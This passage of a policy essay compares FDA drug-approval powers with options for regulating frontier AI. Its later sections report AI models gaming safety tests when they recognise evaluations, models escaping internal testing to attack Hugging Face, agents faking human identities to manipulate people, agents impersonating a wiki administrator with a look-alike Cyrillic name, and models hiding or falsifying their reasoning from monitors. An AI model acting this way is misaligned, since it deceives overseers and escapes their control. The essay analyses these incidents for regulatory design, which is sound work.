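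Congress also told the agency to check whether the drugs approved since 1938 worked. About 4,000 of them were still on the market. The National Academy of Sciences set up thirty panels of six experts to review them. Between 1966 and 1969, the panels rated only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on the ratings, often in court, and by 1984 it had finished 98 per cent of this work. It concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. A veto limited to safety had therefore let many ineffective drugs onto the market, and removing them took roughly two decades.

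### How the veto reached back into research

Under the 1962 system, a company that guesses wrong about what the FDA wants can lose everything it has spent on a drug. Asterisk retells one of Carpenter's examples from 1982, when the young biotechnology company Genentech ran a study without asking whether the agency would accept its measure of success. The FDA rejected the product, to the company's surprise. Firms learned to find out beforehand what the agency would accept, and put "regulatory affairs" departments at the centre of their organisations. The agency now meets them routinely and publishes detailed guidance on the evidence it expects.

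Companies also stop developing drugs that they expect the agency to refuse. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that news outlets rarely report when a firm drops a promising compound halfway through its trials for this reason, even though the agency's power influenced the decision.

The trials follow a standard sequence. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in larger and larger groups of patients. The company then assembles the results, often in hundreds of volumes, for the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell write in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that these experiments account for most of the cost of approval regulation, and the final decision for comparatively little. They argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company has to take the tests seriously because it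 cannot sell without them, and the regulator can set rules for testing because it needs the results to decide.

They add that drug companies make much of their profit from their newest products, partly because patents expire. Even a successful company will therefore need more approvals, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A regulator that dealt with each company only once would have much less influence over its behavior.

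Parts of the drug industry were already adopting randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug, before the FDA demanded them. Carpenter and Ezell trace the agency's idea of phased testing partly to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute. The FDA made these methods standard by making them very hard to avoid. Asterisk's reviewer thinks this sped up their spread, and contrasts it with the rest of healthcare, where a typical research finding takes an estimated 17 years to reach everyday practice.

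Anticipation was only one cause. A company must also get the FDA's permission before it tests a drug on people, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. The agency therefore has both an early and a late veto, and it can give direct orders about how to run a trial, which this report calls safety duties. The history of drug approval shows what a veto can do in combination with those powers, and it is hard to say how much the veto would have achieved without them.

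### A model of testing under a veto

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models how a company should behave when a regulator can only accept or refuse its drug. The company knows more than the regulator about how good the drug is, though neither is certain. It can pay for a trial whose result both will see, pay to submit an application, or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company because a drug that barely works may still be profitable to sell.

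For example, suppose a drug's quality is measured by its chance of succeeding in any one trial, and the regulator wants that chance to be at least 42 per cent. Before any trials, companies with strong candidates estimate it at 40 per cent and companies with weak ones at 20 per cent. The regulator knows that both kinds exist but cannot tell which kind a given drug is. Under the model's rule for learning from results, one success raises the estimate to 50 per cent for a strong drug and 33 per cent for a weak one. A second success raises the weak drug's estimate to 43 per cent, just above the regulator's minimum. The regulator would like to approve strong drugs after one success and weak drugs only after two, but after one success both have the same record.

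Strong drugs pass a first trial twice as often as weak ones, so if half of all candidates are strong, two-thirds of those that pass are strong. The drugs that pass have an average quality of 44 per cent, and the regulator approves them all, knowing that a third fall short. If only three in ten candidates are strong, the average drops to 41 per cent and the regulator can no longer approve them all. It may then refuse some early applications unpredictably, just often enough that a company with a weak drug does equally well by applying early or running another trial. Or it may refuse every early application, so that even strong drugs need another trial and patients wait longer for them.

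Companies whose drugs fail every trial never apply, so the veto keeps the worst drugs off the market without the regulator having to refuse them. It is much less effective at catching drugs slightly below the standard. Carpenter and Ting find that the average quality of approved drugs is often exactly the minimum the regulator would accept. The regulator still benefits, because it can pick acceptable drugs from a population it would have rejected as a whole. But as long as the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, the regulator will approve some bad drugs and fail to approve some good ones.

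The model predicts that mistaken approvals are more common for large companies when they apply early, and for small companies after a long series of trials. Trials are relatively cheap for large companies, so one with a weak drug will readily run another, and the regulator needs few refusals to discourage it from applying early. The regulator can therefore approve more of the early applications from large companies, including some it should have refused. A small company that has kept paying for expensive trials probably believes in its drug, so the regulator trusts it more and is wrong about it more often. Carpenter and Ting tested this on roughly 25 years of FDA approvals and found consistent support for the prediction that, after long testing, bad approvals become less common as companies get larger. Their data are observational and cover only drugs that the agency approved.

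They also found that 2,789 of the 16,723 compounds that companies had tested on people, or 16.7 per cent, led to an application to the agency. Companies had abandoned the others or left their development unresolved. Many of those drugs presumably did not work and would have been dropped under any system, so the share that did not lead to an application is an upper limit on the effect of anticipated refusals.

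### Visible and unseen mistakes

A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug, or by refusing or delaying a helpful one. Miller argues in Issues in Science and Technology that officials have much more reason to fear a bad approval, because its victims can be identified, and it leads to hearings and can end a career. People who die for lack of a drug that is not yet on sale seldom know it exists. He thinks this makes regulators defensive, so they delay anything they are vaguely uneasy about.

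Carpenter and Ting cite two well-known estimates, one of the deaths from approving a harmful drug and one of the deaths from delaying a useful one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, on sale since 1999, in September 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, suggested in a memorandum that the use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, reached American patients late. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, had led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year.

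Neither figure is reliable enough to settle which mistake is worse. Graham's memorandum was controversial, and Miller accuses him of fixating on the dangers of approved drugs. Carpenter and Ting call Wardell's claim plausible, but note that he reached it without rigorous statistics and that they know of nobody who has confirmed or refuted it. A rival account that found fewer deaths and put less of the blame on the FDA also gives hardly any detail. Still, both figures suggest that one decision about one drug can affect tens of thousands of lives.

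Some evidence supports Miller's view that officials lean towards caution. The FDA usually follows the advice of its committees of outside experts, but *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, found that when the agency departs from that advice, it is usually to be more careful. The agency also lost much public trust over Vioxx. In 2000, 61 per cent of Americans said that it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, according to Asterisk, only 36 per cent did.

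But the imbalance can change. In the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer organised to demand faster access to new drugs, and the victims of delay became as visible as the victims of a bad approval. The FDA responded by letting some patients take experimental drugs, and by approving other drugs on fewer trials or on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. Asterisk's reviewer says the agency has lately been the fastest in the world to approve drugs, though Europeans once received new drugs well before Americans did. A regulator's caution depends partly on who is able to complain, and the people who would benefit from an unapproved product often take a long time to find each other.

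### Deciding against a clock

Complaints about delay led to a bargain in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. It now aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for drugs it considers a priority. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

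Under the 1938 law, a drug would go on sale if the agency missed its deadline. That no longer happens, but a missed deadline puts the agency's funding and reputation at risk, so the agency again has a reason to decide on time. Critics suspected that officials would rush approvals to avoid those risks.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested that suspicion in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. They first reported these problems in 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the others. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures of 15 and 5 per cent in July 2008. He admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings,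 but said the agency's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the group sizes as 88 and 226 drugs.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missed warnings made a large difference. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. The study put little more than a quarter of its drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

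Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. They suggest that officials short of time give less thought to labels and risk management plans, which they settle near the end of a review. They allow that deadlines might still do more good than harm if the gain from faster decisions is large enough. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for these, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the earlier study. There is strong evidence that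 decisions cluster before deadlines, but researchers have not firmly established that the clustering causes harm.

### What happens to the agency's influence after approval

Kelsey noticed that withdrawing an approval was "quite a tedious procedure" and thought it wise to resolve every doubt beforehand. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly finds that companies have the most reason to cooperate with the modern FDA just before they enter the market, and that the agency's ability to act drops significantly afterwards.

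Follow-up studies are a good test of this, because the agency often approves a drug with some questions still open, which the company promises to answer later. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which came with 85 commitments to further study. According to *Delays Between Post Marketing Studies and FDA Approvals*, a law firm's summary of the research, 50 of them were still unfulfilled in January 2013. The drugs given a faster review had been tested on fewer patients, and Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013) reports that questions about their safety remained unanswered.

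The companies had little to lose by being late, since they were already selling the drugs. For many years most of these promises also had no legal force. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* notes that companies had agreed to about 90 per cent of the follow-up studies begun between 1990 and 2004 without being required to do them. A law that took effect in March 2008 let the FDA require more of these studies.

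Later results are mixed. After five or six years, companies had completed 54 per cent of the studies that the agency asked for in 2009 and 2010 and had not started 20 per cent. The FDA objected that this calculation combined required studies with voluntary ones and ignored good reasons for delay, according to the *FDA disputes article* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Siebert and colleagues more recently studied drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Where the agency had attached such conditions at approval, companies had met them for nearly nine in ten drugs, RAPS reports. The agency therefore does not inevitably lose influence after approval, and legal power to require a study may be part of the remedy, though the two sets of figures cover different kinds of study and are not strictly comparable.

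Even a completed study may take years to have any effect. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed the growth of tumours. A later trial found that it did not help patients live longer, and the agency revoked that approval in 2011. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on similarly indirect evidence and did not withdraw approval until 2023, although the follow-up trial had found no meaningful benefit. Both cases appear in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

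### Did politicians abuse the veto?

The clearest case is Plan B, an emergency contraceptive that American women could already get with a prescription. Its maker asked the FDA for permission to sell it without one. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, and the agency's own reviewers agreed. The agency still refused in May 2004, and in August 2005 Commissioner Lester Crawford postponed a further decision indefinitely.

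The agency's stated reason was that it had too little evidence about how girls under 16 would use the drug, and later that it was unsure how to enforce an age limit. Critics believed that the Bush administration was deferring to opponents of contraception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2005 that the refusal was unusual in several ways, including that the officials who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with it and did not sign. Carpenter condemns Crawford for going against the data and the consensus within the agency. Miller, who disagrees with Carpenter about much else, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that this criticism is justified.

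In 2006 the FDA allowed sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription to women of 18 and over. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that politics had influenced the agency's earlier decisions on the drug. In 2011 the agency was ready to drop the age limit, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. The limit ended in 2013, after the same judge ordered the government to remove it.

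Officials of both parties used the veto for reasons the evidence did not support. Their refusals left the default in place, so the drug stayed behind the pharmacy counter for women who had no prescription. That was serious for anyone who needed the drug within days and could not see a doctor.

Miller complains that Carpenter overlooks political pressure under President Clinton. He says the FDA approved a dubious female condom after the health secretary called it a "feminist product" and said that delay was unacceptable. He also says the agency searched for reasons to refuse a hormone that increases milk production in cows, because Vice President Gore disliked it. Miller worked at the FDA and is hostile to its leaders from then, so these stories need more support than he gives them. If they are true, politicians could use the approval process to speed up products they favoured as well as to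 hold back ones they disliked.

In June 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced national priority vouchers, which made faster review a formal reward. A company with a voucher can expect a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Congress had created earlier priority vouchers by statute, such as those for drugs against neglected tropical diseases, but it did not pass a law for this one. The agency chooses recipients based on how well their products serve national priorities, including US manufacturing and lower prices.

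Drug-pricing deals soon became part of the programme. On 6 November 2025 the White House announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk to cut the prices of their weight-loss drugs. The same day the FDA awarded vouchers to a Lilly obesity pill and to Novo Nordisk's Wegovy. The agency says that affordability is a legitimate public-health goal and that it can extend a review if the data are inadequate. Critics reply that price doesn't affect whether a drug is safe or effective, and that officials can now reward companies that please the president. They also worry that reviewers cannot examine a drug properly in so short a time.

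A voucher speeds up a decision but does not guarantee approval, and a company that declines to cut its prices can still apply in the ordinary way. The programme is therefore a milder form of linkage than refusing to approve any drug whose maker will not make a deal. But several extra months of sales can be very valuable, and the government is offering them in exchange for price cuts. Congress took price controls out of Kefauver's bill in 1962, and the government has now used vouchers to bring prices back into the approval process without a vote in Congress.

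### What the agency could never order

In all these episodes the FDA was responding to a product that a company had decided to develop. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, points out that the agency does not develop, test or manufacture drugs itself. It can refuse a weak antibiotic, demand a better trial of it and restrict how doctors use it, but it has never been able to order a company to invent a new one.

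The choice of which diseases to work on therefore stayed with companies and whoever paid them. The AI Now Institute observes that market incentives often lead to too little investment in affordable drugs for people whom shareholders do not regard as valuable customers. Refusing drugs cannot change that, so a government that wants a particular drug has to fund the research or promise to buy the result. In 2020 the FDA helped bring about the COVID-19 vaccines by stating early what evidence it would accept, advising companies during their trials and reviewing the data around the clock. Other parts of the government paid for development and ordered hundreds of millions of doses.

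## Which safety measures need only a veto, and which need orders?

A veto is enough when the danger comes from a single act the overseer can foresee, and nothing more needs to be done once that act is stopped. Some frontier AI risks meet these conditions. Others begin as soon as a model exists, even if no one applies to release it, and reducing them takes continuing work that a company may not do unless ordered to. Most such orders are safety duties, which let the company choose its own products and customers. The case for directive power depends on a smaller group of measures, chiefly building defences that no company has offered to build.

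### When stopping is enough

Suppose a company's new chatbot could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Amateurs cannot use it until the company gives them access, so a regulator can prevent this harm by refusing the release, without knowing how to make a safe version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards before releasing new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator with a veto could have demanded evidence that the safeguards worked and left their design to the companies.

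If a model would be dangerous just by existing, the veto has to apply to its training. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. No official at either gate would choose what the company should build instead.

Directing development is harder than vetoing it, because officials need to know what is possible and who can do it. Governments are short of that knowledge. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that both the United States and the European Union struggle to hire AI specialists, who can earn many times a government salary in the private sector. An agency that only has to judge a company's proposal can rely more on the company's own experts, though it still needs enough expertise to check what they say.

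Refusals also have drawbacks. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a drug, and refusing it blocks the safe ones too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Even a short review could therefore take up much of a model's useful life, which is a strong objection to reviewing every new model. Reviewing only the largest projects would reduce this problem, but *Certified Safe* lists filtering out safe models beforehand as one of the main difficulties with its own scheme.

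### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for approval regulation?

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell identified the conditions that allow drug approval to work and concluded that frontier AI might not meet them yet, but that policy or changes in the industry could alter this. Later evidence suggests that AI meets some of the conditions much better than others.

A regulator first needs to define the product it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain an approved AI model on new examples or connect it to software that lets it act for longer without supervision. Either change can make the model more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, which makes the problem worse. To learn about a drug's risks, regulators can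 combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but reports about many variants of a model may not describe the same risk.

Legislators have tried to define the most dangerous models by their cost or the computing power used to train them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They recommend letting an agency set and update the definition. That would help with new models, but it would not settle when a modified model counts as a new one. They say the EU's AI Act often leaves this unclear.

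Identifying the firms is easier. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule, which the government later abandoned, would have applied to about five companies. But Carpenter and Ezell note that many other firms adapt and deploy these models, often without the expertise or access to test them properly. If developers publish the weights, a regulator may not know who those firms are.

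Measuring the risk is much harder. Doctors know that a new drug may damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its likelihood from a sample of patients. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do the same for the worst outcomes of AI, some of which perhaps nobody has imagined. They compare AI testing to the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

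Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether an interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level in a few months.

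A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. In 43 per cent of transcripts, Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

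In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that announcing a test could make a model look safer than it is.

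*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found the opposite error. It studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results significantly, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. A wrong description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The sentence that peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

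If tests always made models look safer than they are, a regulator could compensate by requiring higher scores. But if some tests make models look safer than they are and others make them look more dangerous, a higher pass mark will keep out safe models without reliably stopping dangerous ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness they measure.

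The regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the developer and refuse approval whenever the results are unclear, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But the maker of thalidomide could have run the studies that Kelsey thought were missing. If no existing test can show that a frontier model is safe, the same rule becomes a ban until somebody invents a better test.

Another condition is that the regulator can observe testing and development. The FDA registers every drug that companies are studying in people and sees trial results at roughly the same time as the companies do. Regulators watch banks even more closely. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022, and the Federal Reserve collects hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter.

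Outside scrutiny of AI developers is much more limited and depends on their consent. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One of these reviews, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but the company had the right to veto publication.

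METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact it from the published review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to hear about that kind of doubt and should not have to depend on a developer's goodwill to do so.

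Development, at least in its early stages, is easier to observe than testing. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying the computing power may notice an unreported run. They are less likely to know what the developer's staff do with the model once it is finished.

The last condition is enforcement. It is hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale in the United States, partly because insurers will not pay for it. AI has no equivalent check, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment among the main obstacles to its scheme. A regulator could still punish a large domestic company that broke the rules, but foreign developers may be beyond its reach.

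European drug regulators used to be less strict than the FDA and later moved towards its standards, which offers some hope that other countries would follow a strict AI regulator. But a drug sold only in Europe did not endanger American patients, whereas a model running abroad can attack computers anywhere, so AI regulators may not have decades to wait. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI. They expect regulators to learn by experiment, as the FDA did over most of a century, but acknowledge that harm from the worst AI risks could be hard to recover from.

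### What a veto on release misses

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing. *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that two models were involved. A veto on release would not have prevented the attack, because the harm occurred before any release.

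Safety testing can itself cause such incidents. Moody (2026), in Techdirt, describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. During a security evaluation, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. An approval regime would require many more tests of dangerous abilities, so it would also need rules for containing the models during those tests.

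A veto also doesn't prevent theft. A drug that the FDA has refused does little harm on a shelf, but a thief can copy a refused model and use it. Winter and Bullock point out that a developer whose weights are secure can delay release until safeguards are ready, but that a delay achieves little if a foreign government already has a copy. Rivals may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning into other models. Competitors could use such records to train an imitation more cheaply.

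A veto on release would also do nothing about a powerful model that its developer never intends to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an investigation published by Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning from human monitors or shown them a false version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

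The article relies on anonymous sources, and much of what they describe is what staff believe, so it cannot establish how dangerous any particular model is. It is better evidence of what the companies are considering. One option is to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. A regulator that could only block releases would then have no power over those models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

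Keeping the models internal would also concentrate their benefits. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. Under the internal-use option, companies could sell products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the most capable models to themselves, so each refusal could widen the gap between what a developer and everyone else can do.

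A government might share that advantage. If officials block a public release but let their own agencies use the model, they gain a reason to keep blocking it after the original danger has passed. A cyber agency that relies on a model to break into foreign networks will not want the owners of those networks to use it to find their weaknesses. Unlike a veto on release alone, a veto that applied equally to the developer, the government and the public would remove this incentive.

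An overseer with a veto over training could make companies stop training, as some of their employees want. The veto would not provide the protection and supervision that the models the companies already have still need.

### Sorting the measures that need an order

Each measure below requires someone to act, whether or not a developer has applied for approval. Under some of them, the overseer also chooses what the developer makes or who receives it.

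| Measure | Why a veto on release is not enough | Form of power |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft | Thieves can take a model before its developer seeks approval | Safety duty |
| Keep a working means of shutdown | Staff may need it during training, testing or internal use | Safety duty |
| Report serious incidents | The overseer may not know that the model exists | Safety duty |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Staff may discover a danger long before any release | Safety duty |
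| Fund defences | A refusal does not produce new tools | Public spending, without an order to a developer |
| Make a developer give chosen defenders early access | A refusal keeps the model from them as well | Directive power |
| Make a developer build a defensive system | A refusal cannot bring about a product nobody has proposed | Directive power |

Security is the clearest case for a safety duty, because a theft can undo every other decision about a model. Winter and Bullock prefer to begin with detailed voluntary standards and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the US Defense Department does with its cybersecurity programme for contractors. This gives companies an incentive to comply without ordering all of them to. But a developer that does not want federal money can ignore the standards, and its model may be just as useful to thieves. Closing that gap requires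 a duty that covers every frontier developer.

A means of shutdown also needs continuing attention. A regulator could check it once before approving a release, but the company might later connect the model to systems that are hard to switch off. It might also run internal copies that the regulator never examined. A duty to maintain a means of shutdown can require regular drills and cover those copies too.

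Reporting matters because an overseer cannot respond to an incident it does not know about. Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits from an account that copied an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by an almost identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for many months before it became public. METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

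Employees can supply some of those facts if the law protects them. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover disclosures to the government about substantial and specific dangers even when no one has broken a law. An engineer who happened to notice a model evading its controls could then report it without having to show it was illegal.

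A regulator could make these duties conditions of approval to sell a model. That would work for companies that want to sell, but a company that keeps its best model in-house doesn't need that approval. The duties therefore need to apply by law, with their own penalties.

Winter and Bullock argue that powers to gather information, evaluate models and improve security are less open to abuse than stronger powers. This is plausible as long as every covered developer has the same duties. But a security order could let officials decide which researchers may use a model, or require a company to move it to a government site. Such an order would be partly directive, even though it had a safety purpose.

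### Does safety need someone to direct development?

One argument for directive power is that vetoes alone leave some safety work undone. According to Mills, researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. An overseer can block every model that lacks such a solution, but blocking models does not produce the solution, repair the hospital software that a dangerous model could attack, or develop a vaccine against a virus that such a model helped to design. Companies may neglect this work because most of the benefit would go to people who are not their customers.

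Foreign competition makes the argument stronger. Winter and Bullock, who oppose heavy regulation, think AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if liberal democracies restricted it. A country that had only blocked its own companies' models might then lack the tools to defend itself against a foreign one. Someone who accepts this may conclude that the government should decide what its companies build while there is still time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, takes the idea furthest. According to Winter and Bullock, he expects the United States to bar private companies from working on transformative AI and to spend trillions of dollars on its own "AGI Manhattan Project", starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028.

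Much of this argument shows that somebody has to pay for safety work, but not that somebody has to order it. Governments could pay for AI defences much as they paid for COVID-19 vaccines. Grants suit research whose result nobody can specify in advance, such as a way to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. A prize works better when judges can check success, for instance by testing whether a tool finds and repairs known flaws in hospital software. If companies can already make something but have too few customers, the government can buy it. A company can decline any of these offers, so it keeps a veto over what it builds.

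Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, has proposed defensive acceleration, which concentrates on technologies that help defenders more than attackers. It is meant to avoid the closed, centralised development that Aschenbrenner expects. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise independent evaluators and expand their own testing bodies. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost, so they would tolerate a great deal of waste.

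Companies can also share a powerful model with defenders voluntarily. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* rejects compulsory approval but calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders new tools early. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The company chose its partners itself, so this required no directive power, but the public had no say in who received the model.

Foreign competition is a stronger reason to pay for defences, which are useful whoever builds the dangerous model, than to take command of the whole industry. Neither an American order nor an American veto binds a Chinese company. A government project might produce a powerful model before its foreign rivals, but they could still build their own or steal the American one. Restraining them would take an international agreement or control over something they need, such as advanced chips.

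Paying for safety work has limits too. Grants and prizes can take years, and generous payments can make a company so dependent on one government customer that it loses much of its practical freedom to refuse. Payment may also fail when only one company has a suitable model. Suppose criminals are using a stolen model to attack hospitals, and the only company whose model can find the flaws they exploit will not share it at any price. A veto would not help in this case, but an order to share the model could save lives.

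Winter and Bullock recognise that in a real emergency a government might need to act this quickly, and even force a company to modify a model. But they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, because officials could use them to punish a company they disliked. The hospital case supports an order to share an existing model with named defenders until the attacks stop. Aschenbrenner's project would need far more, including lasting control over what the industry builds and a ban on private competitors.

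## How did the US government come to block AI models in 2026?

The US government gained a working veto over frontier models in June 2026 without any new law. President Trump first ordered officials to design a voluntary review. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. By the end of the month, OpenAI had restricted its next release at the government's request. In the meantime, officials approved the customers who could use these models, which also gave the government some directive power.

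### The executive order of 2 June

The change of course began with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not release to the general public. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes it as extraordinarily good at finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm HSF Kramer says it reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Anthropic let the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies test the model through a programme called Project Glasswing.

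At the start of his second term, Trump scrapped President Biden's rule that AI companies must share their safety test results with the federal government (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals,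 community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

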